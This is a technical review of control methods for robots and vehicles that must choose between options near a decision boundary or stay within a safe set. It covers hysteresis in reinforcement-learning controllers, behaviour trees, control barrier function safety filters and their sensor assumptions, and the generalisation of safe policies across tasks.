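Random errors do less harm than errors that always point the wrong way. Suppose the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, and the true offset x is within that range. The controller then goes right with probability (ε + x)/(2ε), so the car's average sideways speed is x/ε. The noise in effect turns the jump into a ramp, and the car drifts away from the centre as it does under the continuous controller in the earlier model, with L = 1/ε. For errors of up to 10 centimetres, L is 10 per second, and the car usually leaves the centre quickly. For errors of up to 50 centimetres, L is only 2 per second.

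### Results from robust hybrid control

Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006), in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that worst-case errors can hold any controller without memory at such a boundary. Their theorem has two main assumptions:

- The velocity of the closed loop is bounded on every bounded region, and from every start the motion can continue forever.
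- Arbitrarily close to each point of the boundary, there are starts from which the system stays on one side for some time and starts from which it stays on the other.

The theorem states that for any ε > 0 and any start within ε of the boundary, some sequence of errors, each no larger than ε, keeps the system within ε of the boundary while it remains in a chosen bounded region. In obstacle avoidance, this region can be the area that a vehicle must leave to avoid a crash. The theorem covers both continuous controllers and controllers that jump. It shows that harmful errors exist, but not that an ordinary sensor is likely to produce them.

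The same paper gives a remedy that uses *hysteresis*, or switching with memory. The controller stores a mode, such as "go to the left-hand bin". Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, which decreases while that mode is active. The controller changes mode only when the current mode's function is clearly larger than another's.

In one example, a robot arm carries objects to either of two bins, at positions −1 and 1, and each bin has its own function. The arm may switch bins once the function for its current bin reaches 1.3 times the other, and must switch once it is more than twice the other. If the functions are squared distances to the bins, an arm heading left on the line between them may switch only when it is at least 0.066 to the right of the midpoint. At the midpoint, a measurement error smaller than 0.066 therefore cannot make the arm switch, and the arm then moves left, away from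 the point where it could.

Sanfelice and colleagues proved that this kind of controller tolerates some measurement noise. For every closed, bounded set of starting states and every required accuracy, there is a limit on measurement error below which the system reaches the target to that accuracy and stays there. The proof requires a continuous model of the system and a suitable Lyapunov function for each mode. It does not give the limit, so the designer has to work that out for each system.

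### Two learned controllers that noise defeats

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, tested whether noise causes this failure in reinforcement learning. Their first task was to bring a point on a circle to angle zero, much like the turntable that has to return to 0°. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm whose network outputs the mean and spread of a continuous action. The reward depended only on the distance from the target, so both directions were equally good from the far side. PPO learned to move clockwise from the upper half of the circle and anticlockwise from the lower half.

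The simulations added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured position. The point reached the target from one start in the upper half and one in the lower half. When it started exactly opposite the target, it was still near its start after four seconds.

In the second task, a vehicle moved forwards at constant speed and had to steer past an obstacle. The controller was a DQN (deep Q-network), which scores five steering values and picks the highest-scoring one (argmax), so it can jump between values in a way that a continuous controller cannot. With noise of magnitude 0.1 on the sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle from starts 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but still crashed from a start on the line.

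Their remedy, HyRL, adds hysteresis to the trained policy:

1. Train an ordinary policy, and find its *critical points*, where nearby starts lead in opposite directions. On the circle, this is the point opposite the target.
2. Divide the states into two regions that meet at the critical points.
3. Extend each region past the critical points. To do this, run the motion under each region's policy backwards in time from near the critical points, and add the states that it reaches on the other side. On the circle, half a second of backward motion extended each region by 0.13π radians, so the two overlapped by 0.26π radians, or 47°.
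4. Train a new policy on each extended region, starting from the original one. On the circle, one learns only to move clockwise and the other only anticlockwise, so neither network has to approximate a jump.
5. Store which policy is active, and change it only when the measured state leaves that policy's region.

De Priester and colleagues compared HyRL with the original PPO and DQN controllers under the same noise signals. They ran each task from five starting points and began HyRL in each of its two modes. On the circle, PPO again got stuck opposite the target, while HyRL reached the target every time. In the obstacle task, DQN crashed when it started near the centre line, while HyRL always passed the obstacle. When HyRL started inside the overlap, its initial mode determined which direction it took.

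### How wide the overlap must be

Suppose the two regions overlap for offsets from −w/2 to w/2, and each measurement is wrong by at most ε in either direction.

- In "right" mode, the controller switches to "left" only if it reads an offset below −w/2. The true offset is then below −w/2 + ε.
- In "left" mode, it switches to "right" only if it reads an offset above w/2. The true offset is then above w/2 − ε.

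Errors can flip the mode back and forth at a single position only if that position satisfies both conditions, which requires w < 2ε. If w is greater than 2ε, then after switching to "left" the car would have to move right by at least w − 2ε before it could switch back, but "left" mode moves it left. A real car may keep drifting right by a distance d while the steering responds, so w should exceed 2ε + d.

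De Priester and colleagues require only that the overlap be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If "magnitude" means the largest error in either direction, the overlap needs to be twice that wide. The overlap on the circle is 0.82 radians, well above the 0.2 required for errors of 0.1. The obstacle runs show only that the overlap is at least 0.11. If it were exactly 0.11, a vehicle on the centre line could be measured at 0.1 on one cycle and −0.1 on the next. These readings fall outside the overlap on opposite sides, so the mode could change every cycle. The successful runs therefore do not prove that this controller withstands every error of up to 0.1.

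The task limits how wide the overlap can be, because both choices must work everywhere in it. In the yellow-light example, a car at 15 metres per second can safely either stop or go from anywhere in a 21-metre stretch, so the overlap can be at most 21 metres wide.

For the car and the tree, the overlap shrinks as the car approaches. With t seconds left, a car that moves sideways at 1 metre per second and must end up a metre from the centre can pass on either side if its offset is at most t − 1 metres. The overlap is two metres wide two seconds before the tree and disappears one second before it. With errors of up to 10 centimetres, the overlap becomes too narrow 1.1 seconds before the tree, so the controller should have committed by then.

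### Several obstacles

de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, extended the method to vehicles that have to pass many obstacles. The controller stores both the direction in which to pass an obstacle and which obstacle it is currently avoiding. The researchers trained the policies on a single obstacle and transformed the coordinates to reuse them for others. This relies on assumptions about the layout: the obstacles are stationary and equal in size, the vehicle sees at most one at a time, and it sees none from the target.

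The MultiHyRL simulations used fields of eight and ten obstacles, with no noise, noise in position, noise in orientation, or noise in both. The noise changed sign at every sample, which is close to the worst case for a controller whose output jumps. An ordinary PPO controller got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting states without noise and from many with it. MultiHyRL reached the target in every run, though without noise its paths were usually slightly longer than PPO's.

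An overlap wider than ε is not enough for a guarantee, although the paper again states that it is. The paper's position errors alternate between (ε, −ε) and (−ε, ε), which are 2√2 ε apart, so the overlap in that direction would need to be wider than 2√2 ε. For the largest position error in the tests, 0.2, that is more than 0.57.

Training a controller to withstand noise does not remove its need for memory. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a DQN controller that allows for worst-case measurement errors. In simulations with moving pedestrians, it kept a greater distance from them and collided less often under noise than an ordinary DQN. MultiHyRL's developers argue that such controllers can still switch back and forth between decisions at a boundary because they have no memory. The theorem on worst-case errors supports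 this argument, although a greater safety distance remains useful away from the boundary.

### What hysteresis leaves unsolved

A controller with hysteresis must still choose its first mode. Either mode works inside the overlap, so MultiHyRL picks one at random and switches if the vehicle is outside that mode's region. A designer can also compare the first reading with the middle of the overlap. If the reading is wrong by less than w/2, the chosen mode always works. The physical latch that makes this comparison can remain undecided, but very rarely does if it has enough time.

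The switching test can also fail, at least in the mathematical model. Sanfelice, Teel and colleagues consider a state exactly on the edge of a region in *On the robustness to measurement noise and unmodeled dynamics of stability*. A tiny error puts the first reading inside the region, so the rules forbid a switch. Tiny errors put all later readings outside it, so the rules also forbid the current mode from continuing. The equations then have no solution, so a proof about their solutions doesn't cover this case.

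One remedy is to let the conditions for staying and for switching overlap, so that small errors never rule out both. The robot arm's controller does this by permitting a switch at a ratio of 1.3 but not requiring one until the ratio exceeds 2. Another remedy is to filter the measurements before the test, though this also delays the response to real changes. The paper adds a minimum time between switches to allow for sensors and actuators that respond quickly but not instantly.

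*Generalized solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (Sanfelice, Goebel and Teel, 2008) later showed that a broader definition of a solution covers exactly the motions that arise with measurement noise. A designer who uses that definition can therefore include noise in the analysis from the start.

Many sensor errors have no strict bound, and those larger than the assumed bound can still change the mode. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the overlap extends three standard deviations to either side, about one reading in 740 changes the mode of a car in the centre. With five standard deviations, about one in 3.5 million does. A single false switch early on does little harm, because the car can still pass on the other side. A constant error, such as one from a camera that points slightly to one side, is worse because the controller may hold the wrong mode throughout.

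A stored choice can also become outdated. If a cyclist moves into the gap on the right, a controller that tests only the car's offset from the tree will keep going right. Learned driving planners face a similar trade-off. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduces MomAD, a planner that reduces sudden changes by favouring new candidate paths that match its previous plan. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports an example where MomAD's plans drifted further apart over three consecutive cycles. The paper's own planner, StableDrive, uses only the history that still fits the current situation, and its plans stayed closer together and nearer the correct path. The paper illustrates this with cars that restart, accelerate, slow down in dense traffic and stop. A controller with hysteresis needs a similar exception that lets a new hazard cancel the stored choice.

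### A neural controller inside a behaviour tree

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, combine a stored choice with a limit on completion time. A *behaviour tree* is a set of conditions and actions that a program checks repeatedly in order of priority. Theirs has three controllers:

1. An emergency controller acts if the system is too close to an unsafe state.
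2. Otherwise, a conventional controller acts if the neural network has used up its time allowance, τ₂.
3. Otherwise, the neural network acts.

Without hysteresis, the emergency controller might push the system just inside the safe limit, and the conventional controller might then push it out again. The tree therefore uses two regions, one inside the other. The emergency controller takes over when the system leaves the larger region and keeps control until the system reaches the smaller one. The conventional controller must be able to finish the task from every state in the smaller region.

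Sprague and Ögren proved that this tree stays safe and reaches its goal within a fixed time. Adding the network raises the time limit by at most τ₂, however badly the network performs. The proof assumes that the emergency controller works, that no other controller can cross its safety margin in a single step, and that the conventional controller reaches the goal in bounded time from its own region. If the conventional controller starts outside that region, it must either reach the goal or leave the larger region in finite time, so the emergency controller can bring the system back.

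The network's time limit creates another boundary, but it is harmless. If the network has almost finished at τ₂, a controller with the same goal takes over, and any unsafe state triggers the emergency controller.

They demonstrated the tree by swinging up a pendulum on a simulated cart. The impulse in the table is the size of the control input, added up over the run.

| Controller | Time to finish | Impulse (N·s) |
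|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10.3 s | 3.73 |
| Behaviour tree | 14.8 s | 4.48 |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.2 s | 8.40 |

The guarantee therefore added 4.5 seconds to the network's time, but the tree still finished well before the conventional controller. The paper's check of the pendulum example appears to swap the names of the two regions, though the algorithm uses them in the right order.

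The proof does not model measurement errors. With errors of up to ε, the edges of the two regions would have to be more than 2ε apart to prevent repeated switching. The emergency controller would also need an extra safety margin of ε, because the state could be up to ε past the switching threshold before it takes over.

### Planners that flip or freeze

A planner that compares whole routes can alternate between them even when its map is accurate. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives examples on a small grid where two corridors lead to the same goal at equal path cost. If the robot replans at every step, a rounding error or the order in which the program stores routes can change which corridor ranks first. The robot then keeps changing direction at the entrance.

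Planners can also wait indefinitely. Suppose it costs 2 units to start moving and 1 unit to wait for one step. A planner that compares only these immediate costs waits at every step, although after three steps waiting has cost 3 units, more than starting would have. In another of Howard's examples, the robot pauses to reconsider whenever two routes differ by less than 2%. If small updates keep the difference below 2%, the robot never leaves.

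To counter flipping, Howard proposes that the robot follow a chosen route for several steps and change only if another is better by a fixed margin. The robot may abandon the route early if it becomes unsafe, a much better one appears, or new observations change the situation. Freezing needs a different remedy, because a robot that sticks to its current choice may keep waiting. Howard suggests that the robot take the best safe step after a fixed number of idle cycles, or that the penalty for waiting grow over time.

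Howard constructed these examples by hand, so they show how flipping and freezing could arise but not how often they do. In the paper's only simulation, an agent that had found poisoned food avoided the places it associated with the experience, and in one case took a 12-move route to food instead of a 10-move one. Howard notes that the agent neither flipped nor froze. The simulation is better evidence of the harm from outdated memory than of indecision between nearly equal options.

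### Other ways to commit

A minimum commitment time prevents alternation by making the controller keep each choice for a period τ. Suppose measurements may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. A car just under 10 centimetres to the right of the centre may be measured as being on the left, so it goes left. To be sure of being measured on the left next time, it must get more than 10 centimetres to the left of the centre. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, this takes about 0.2 seconds, so the controller must keep its choice for at least that long. In general, τ must be at least 2ε divided by the sideways speed, where ε is the largest measurement error. This is the time needed to cross the minimum overlap for hysteresis.

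Hysteresis and a commitment time fail under different conditions. If the tyres slip and the car moves sideways at half the expected speed, a commitment time of 0.2 seconds is too short, but hysteresis still works because it tests the car's position. If the measurement errors are far larger than expected, a commitment time still limits how often the controller can reverse, whereas hysteresis does not. Robot policies that carry out a chunk of several actions before reading the state again also commit for a fixed time. A designer can combine the two methods, as long as an emergency can interrupt both.

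A fixed tie-break, such as "if the costs are equal, go right", stops flipping caused by the order in which a program stores equal routes. It does little against measurement noise, because noisy costs are rarely exactly equal. If the rule also covers nearly equal costs, the car may instead alternate between routes when the cost difference is close to the cutoff for "nearly equal".

Stopping first makes the alternation less dangerous but does not prevent it. With the reaction time and braking from the yellow-light example, a car at 15 metres per second needs 24 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the tree, it has 0.4 seconds, or four control cycles, before it must brake. Once stopped, it can average many readings before choosing a side. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller, but does not reduce a constant error.

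Stopping delays the car and may obstruct traffic behind it. The car also needs a way to commit to a choice once it has stopped. In the MultiHyRL simulations, the ordinary PPO vehicles could stop, but many got stuck in front of an obstacle and never reached the target.

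## Smoothness and sensor assumptions in safety filters

A stored choice can stop a robot from alternating between left and right, but it doesn't keep the robot away from walls or people. Engineers often use a *safety filter* for this, a component that changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the system in a safe set. The proposed action can come from any controller, including a neural network with no guarantees. The filter's guarantee is a theorem whose assumptions about smoothness and sensors can fail in a real robot.

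### How a filter corrects an action

Most filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive on the safe states. Suppose the system's velocity is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the action u. The rate of change of h is then p(x) + q(x)·u, where x is the state, p is the rate when the action is zero, and q measures how strongly the action affects h. At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

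minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_des is the proposed action, and α limits how fast h may fall, as before. If u_des satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter shifts it in the direction of q just far enough to satisfy the condition. This optimization problem is a *quadratic program*, because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear.

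A robot moves along a straight track towards a line marking an unsafe area. Its distance from the line is x metres, and dx/dt = u. With h = x and α(h) = ah, the condition is u ≥ −ax, as for the robot approaching a wall. If a is 1 per second and the robot is half a metre from the line, the filter changes a command of −2 metres per second to −0.5. Even if the main controller always pushes as hard as it can towards the line, the distance is x₀e^(−at), where x₀ is the starting distance, and never reaches zero.

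The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The model is correct. If the floor slopes and the robot also slides towards the line at 0.1 metres per second, it ends up 0.1 metres inside the unsafe area.
- The filtered controller is sufficiently smooth, usually Lipschitz continuous. This ensures that each starting state leads to exactly one path.
- The filter knows the state, or at least a limit on the error in its estimate.
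- The filter updates the action often enough. If it holds each action for Δt seconds, one step changes the distance from x to (1 − aΔt)x. With a = 1 and a hold of 1.5 seconds, a robot one metre from the line ends the step half a metre past it. To prevent this, aΔt must be at most 1.

The optimisation must also have a solution that the motors can carry out. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) lists modified barrier conditions for uncertain models and for actions held constant between samples. These conditions are still linear in the action, so a filter can handle them with the same kind of optimisation.

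### When the optimiser's answer jumps

With a single constraint, the size of the correction is the shortfall in the barrier condition divided by the size of q. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz wherever q is not zero. Because this property is local, the Lipschitz constant can differ from place to place, and it can grow without limit as q approaches zero.

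*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) illustrates this with a vehicle that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre, and the vehicle is 3 metres from its centre and moving at 2 metres per second. With both gains in the paper's condition set to 1 per second, a vehicle heading 15° to the left of the centre must turn left at 2.3 radians per second or more. At 1° to either side, it must turn further towards that side at 38 radians per second or more. If it heads straight for the centre, no turning rate satisfies the condition. The filter has to choose a side, like the car in front of the tree, and it cannot brake because the speed is constant.

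The output of a filter with several constraints can also jump when every formula in the filter is smooth. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives an example with two action components, u₁ and u₂, and a parameter s that describes the state. The desired action is (−2, 0), and the constraints are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + su₂ ≥ 1 + s. At s = 0, the constraints force u₁ to be 1 and leave u₂ free, so the filter outputs (1, 0). When s is slightly above zero, u₁ is still at most 1, so su₂ must be at least s. This means u₂ must be at least 1, and the output jumps to (1, 1) however small s is. The jump happens at s = 0 because the two constraints become parallel there and the constraint matrix loses rank.

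In another of their examples, the answer has no jump but can be arbitrarily steep. The filter computes the smallest action with u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + su₂ ≥ 1 + r, where r also depends on the state. When r is positive and at most s²/2, the answer is (1, r/s). A small change in r within that range changes u₂ by 100 times as much if s is 0.01, and by 1,000 times as much if s is 0.001. Some action always satisfies both constraints strictly, so a smooth safe controller exists, as it does for a strict barrier function. The filter does not produce that controller because it always selects the permitted action nearest to the desired one.

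Agrawal and colleagues restore smoothness by starting from a safe controller known to be Lipschitz. At each state, they draw a ball around its action that just touches the nearest constraint, and pick the point in the ball closest to the desired action. They prove that the resulting controller is always safe and Lipschitz, and it has a simple formula that needs no solver. But the ball leaves out many safe actions. In the second example, with s = 2 and r = 0, the original filter uses an action of size 1, while the new one uses an action of size 1.55. The designer also needs the initial safe controller, and the paper describes general ways to construct one, each with its own conditions on the constraints.

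Many designers instead add a *slack variable*, which lets the filter violate a constraint at a penalty. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves that such a filter is Lipschitz under mild conditions, but the filter corrects only part of any violation and leaves the rest as slack. For example, suppose the filter minimises the squared correction plus 100 times the squared slack. If the robot on the track would exceed its permitted speed by 1 metre per second, the filter removes 0.99 of that and leaves 0.01. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that slack can compromise the safety guarantee, and instead assumes that the active constraints never become linearly dependent. That assumption holds for almost all choices of coefficients, but designers still have to check it for their system.

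### Limiting how fast the action can change

The method of Liu and colleagues puts a low-pass filter between the optimiser and the motors. The optimiser chooses an auxiliary input ν, and the action u_f that reaches the motors follows it gradually:

du_f/dt = (ν − u_f)/τ,

where τ is a time constant. The barrier condition applies to u_f, so the smoothing does not come after the safety check and undo it. Two further conditions keep u_f between its limits, u_min and u_max, and bound its rate of change:

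−k(u_f − u_min) ≤ du_f/dt ≤ k(u_max − u_f).

The action therefore never changes faster than k(u_max − u_min), which makes it Lipschitz in time but not necessarily in the state. Two vehicles in almost the same position could still receive different values of ν and gradually turn opposite ways.

Liu and colleagues tested the filtered method on a simulated unicycle that had to pass a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it. They compared it with an ordinary barrier method and with one that added a penalty for changing the action between steps. The filtered method gave the smoothest motion. The penalty barely improved smoothness, and with an initial heading of 15° it left the optimiser without a solution partway through the run. Each optimisation took less than 10 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond control step. The simulations had no measurement noise, and the team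 did not test the method on a physical robot.

The smoothness slows the vehicle's response. In the main test, the turning rate could range from −5 to 5 radians per second and k was 1 per second. From a full right turn, the vehicle then needs at least 0.7 seconds to stop turning and 2.3 seconds to reach a left turn of 4 radians per second. A larger k allows faster but more abrupt reversals. The designer has several such parameters to tune, and the guarantee holds only if all the constraints can be satisfied together at every moment. The safety theorem also assumes that ν is Lipschitz, although ν comes from an optimisation like the one that caused the original problem.

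### A sensor that reads 0.2 metres too far

The robot on the track has a correct model, a smooth filter and fast updates, so it isolates the effect of a sensor error. Suppose its sensor always overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres. The filter then enforces u ≥ −a(x + 0.2). If the main controller keeps pushing towards the line, the robot moves according to

dx/dt = −a(x + 0.2), so x(t) = −0.2 + (x₀ + 0.2)e^(−at).

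If a = 1 per second and the robot starts one metre from the line, it crosses the line after 1.8 seconds and settles 0.2 metres inside the unsafe area. The sensor reads zero there, so the filter treats the robot as exactly on the line. Changing a affects how quickly the robot gets there but not where it stops.

If x̂ is the measured distance, enforcing u ≥ −a(x̂ − 0.2) adds a margin that cancels the sensor's 0.2-metre overestimate, so the robot settles on the line. The same margin protects against any smaller overestimate, but an overestimate of 0.3 metres would still take the robot 0.1 metres over the line. With an accurate sensor, the robot stops 0.2 metres short. With a sensor that underestimates by 0.2 metres, it stops 0.4 metres short, which may be too far away for a warehouse robot that has to reach a shelf.

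### What a measurement-robust barrier requires of perception

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalised this margin to systems with many state variables. If the estimate x̂ is within ε of the true state, the barrier condition at the true state can differ from the condition at x̂ only by an amount that depends on ε and the Lipschitz constants of its terms. The filter therefore requires

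p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where L_p, L_q and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of p, q and α(h). For the robot on the track, p is always 0 and q is always 1, so L_p and L_q are zero and L_α is a. The condition becomes u ≥ −a(x̂ − ε), which is the margin from the example.

The term L_q‖u‖ matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. A strong action then carries more risk, because the filter is less sure what it will do. If ε is too large, no action satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues prove that one exists if, at every safe state,

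ε < ½ max(‖q‖/L_q, (p + α(h))/(L_p + L_α)).

In other words, the error must be small enough that either the action still has a predictable effect on h or the system stays safe without any action. The robot on the track can tolerate any error because it can always back away. A system whose actions have little effect in some states needs an accurate estimate in those states.

This requirement is hard to meet for a neural network that estimates the state from camera images, because ε has to bound the error on every image the robot may encounter. Developers usually report average error. Suppose a network has an average error of 2 centimetres but is wrong by half a metre on one image in a thousand. At 20 images per second, a margin of 0.2 metres would be too small about once every 50 seconds.

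Dean and colleagues relate the error bound to the amount of training data. In their model, the error at a state is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ, and L and σ are constants. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, reducing the bound to 0.1 requires 100 examples within that distance of every state. Adding examples without reducing γ cannot bring the bound below 0.05. This suggests collecting the most data where the filter tolerates the least error, which may not be where the robot spends most of its time.

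Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to stay upright. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the run did not strictly meet the theorem's assumption, although the vehicle stayed safe. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of sample points, which can miss a steeper slope between those points.

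The theorem also requires a Lipschitz controller, and Dean and colleagues had not proved that their optimisation always produces one. A version with slack always produces a Lipschitz controller, but it does not strictly enforce the safety condition.

### Occlusion, missed detections, jumps and delay

A fixed error bound works for a sensor with a small, steady error. Other faults make the error grow over time, or make it too large for any useful margin to cover.

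*Delay* is the easiest to include. If the robot approaches the line at up to 2 metres per second and each reading is 0.1 seconds old, the reading can overestimate the distance by a further 0.2 metres. Adding this to the original sensor error gives a margin of 0.4 metres. If the robot is avoiding a person instead of a fixed line, the margin must also cover the distance the person can move during the delay. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) estimates moving obstacles from sampled measurements and calculates a set of states guaranteed to contain the obstacle's true state, provided that the limits on measurement noise and on disturbances to the obstacle's motion are known.

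A *missed detection* can produce a very large error. Suppose the robot is one metre from the line, but its sensor fails to detect the line and returns the maximum range of 10 metres. A margin of 9 metres would cover this error but make the robot useless. A better response is to keep the last good reading and increase the margin with time. At 2 metres per second, a margin of 0.2 metres grows to 0.8 metres after 0.3 seconds without a detection. This works only if the system detects that a reading is missing. It also fails if a camera has never detected a pedestrian, because there is no earlier reading to keep. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) observes that earlier filters based on probabilities assumed a known, fixed number of objects.

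Occlusion creates a similar problem, but the robot can work out where its view is blocked. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) assumes that a moving obstacle could be anywhere in the hidden region and has a known maximum speed. A pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second could be 3 metres outside the region after 1.5 seconds, so the robot has to plan for the hidden region plus a 3-metre margin around it. When the robot recalculates the hidden region, its boundary can jump. A state that was safe under the old boundary may not be safe under the new one, so the method has to certify the current state again after each update.

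A jump in the estimate can break the smoothness assumption without breaking the error bound. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the line, and the sensor reads 0.2 metres too high on one cycle and 0.2 metres too low on the next. Both errors are within the bound, but the measured distance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 metres. With a = 1 and a margin of 0.2 metres, the permitted speed drops from 0.5 to 0.1 metres per second in one cycle. A heavy robot can't slow down that quickly, and the filtered method's limit on the rate of change can leave the optimiser without a solution. Smoothing the estimate reduces the jump but adds delay, which requires a larger margin.

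*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) lets the error bound vary with the state and time, and sets it separately for each state variable. The filter still needs the bound in advance, so a designer must decide how it should change when the sensor detects nothing.

A robot-arm experiment in *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) includes some of these faults. The monitor scores each proposed action by whether the object is visible, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. If the predicted score falls below zero, the monitor adjusts the action in the direction that raises the score. When the vision system fails to separate the object from its background, the grasp score drops to zero, which makes the monitor more cautious. These failures occurred in fewer than 2% of frames.

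The monitor updates its visual scores 10 times per second, but the arm receives 20 commands per second, so some commands rely on an older image. Ahmed and Begum did not measure how this delay affects safety.

On two tasks with a real arm, the success rate rose from 20–25% without the monitor to 100% with it, over 50 runs per condition. Fifty successes out of 50 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The 25% figure cannot be exact, because 25% of 50 runs is 12.5. The monitor learned its safe set from simulated trials with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30°, and its predictions became unreliable beyond those limits.

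With no constraint on the monitor's score, its corrections rescued 20% of unsafe states. Smoothing the score by limiting its Lipschitz constant raised this to 35%. When Ahmed and Begum also gave the score a useful slope, by training it to peak at demonstrated actions and fall off steadily around them, the corrections rescued every unsafe state.

### Policies trained to be smooth

Developers can also make the main controller smoother, so that sensor noise causes less jitter and wear. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) adds two penalties to reinforcement learning. One penalises actions that differ from a prediction based on the previous state, and the other penalises rapid changes in the trend of the actions. With the PPO algorithm, these penalties reduced a measure of high-frequency motion by an average of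 43% across six simulated tasks.

The average reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to jump forwards. Kwak and Hwang suggest that the penalty smoothed the actions too much where the robot needed to change them quickly. Their explanation is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it, because the drop is much smaller than the spread between runs (about 1,000) and the reward rose slightly when they used a different learning algorithm.

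*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) reports a clearer limit to smoothness in a simulated humanoid robot. Penalising a walking policy during training when its Lipschitz constant exceeded 2.0 reduced average energy use from 7.6 to 5.1 joules, although the results varied widely. Lowering the threshold further made the robot unstable. Balance requires a strong enough response to a small tilt, even though it involves no choice between separate actions.

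Their alternative sets different limits for different directions, based on how stiff the robot should be. For example, the hand can yield to a push while the body keeps its height. When they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight attached to a real robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without a limit.

A limit on steepness also widens the ramp between left and right. At 2 radians per metre, a swing of 1 radian takes up at least half a metre of offset. Kwak and Hwang tested, among other systems, a pendulum that can swing up in either direction, and its average reward changed little. But an average over ordinary starts can hide failures close to the boundary, as it did in the driving experiments by Zou and colleagues. Their controller avoids the conflict between limiting steepness and keeping the ramp narrow because it can switch abruptly between candidate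 actions.

### When safety makes the task harder to learn

A general-purpose robot receives a task description as well as sensor readings, which adds a second map that can be steep, from the task to the controller that performs it. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) compares this map with and without a safety requirement.

Their theorem concerns a linear system, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t, where w_t is a disturbance. A matrix Q specifies the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and another matrix R sets the cost of actions. In both cases the controller is a linear rule u = K(Q)x. One version, K_unsafe, gives the best expected performance. The other, K_safe, gives the best performance under the worst disturbance of a limited total size. The theorem states that

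Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the map from Q to K, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. α is at most 1 and measures how closely the direction with the slowest natural decay matches the directions in which actions have the strongest effect and the smallest penalty.

The factor c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than 1, in which case the theorem does not show that safety makes the map steeper. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, c is 1/(6‖A‖), which is 3.3 for ‖A‖ = 0.05 and 0.83 for ‖A‖ = 0.2. The theorem also requires the matrices to be symmetric and to commute, and the system to settle quickly by itself, which in this example means ‖A‖ < 0.26. In numerical tests, the safe map was consistently steeper even when c was below 1 or the system did not meet these conditions.

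Slutzky and colleagues then trained networks to imitate teachers that either respected or ignored safety. One network flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. Another, a small language model, carried out customer-records tasks in a simulated web browser, where the safety rules included warning the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the average difference between each network's output and its teacher's, but the scales of the two settings are not comparable.

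| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids marked regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The safe teachers were almost as easy to copy on the training tasks but much harder to copy on new ones. These errors measure imitation, not how often the quadcopter entered a marked region or the language model broke a rule. The link to steepness is also indirect outside the linear system, because Slutzky and colleagues did not measure the Lipschitz constant of the quadcopter's or the language model's task map.

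If safe behaviour changes more sharply from task to task, a strict limit on a network's overall steepness could harm safety on new tasks more than it harms ordinary performance. A designer can partly avoid this by limiting the network's sensitivity to sensor readings but not to the task description.

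## Verified advisory networks and accident records

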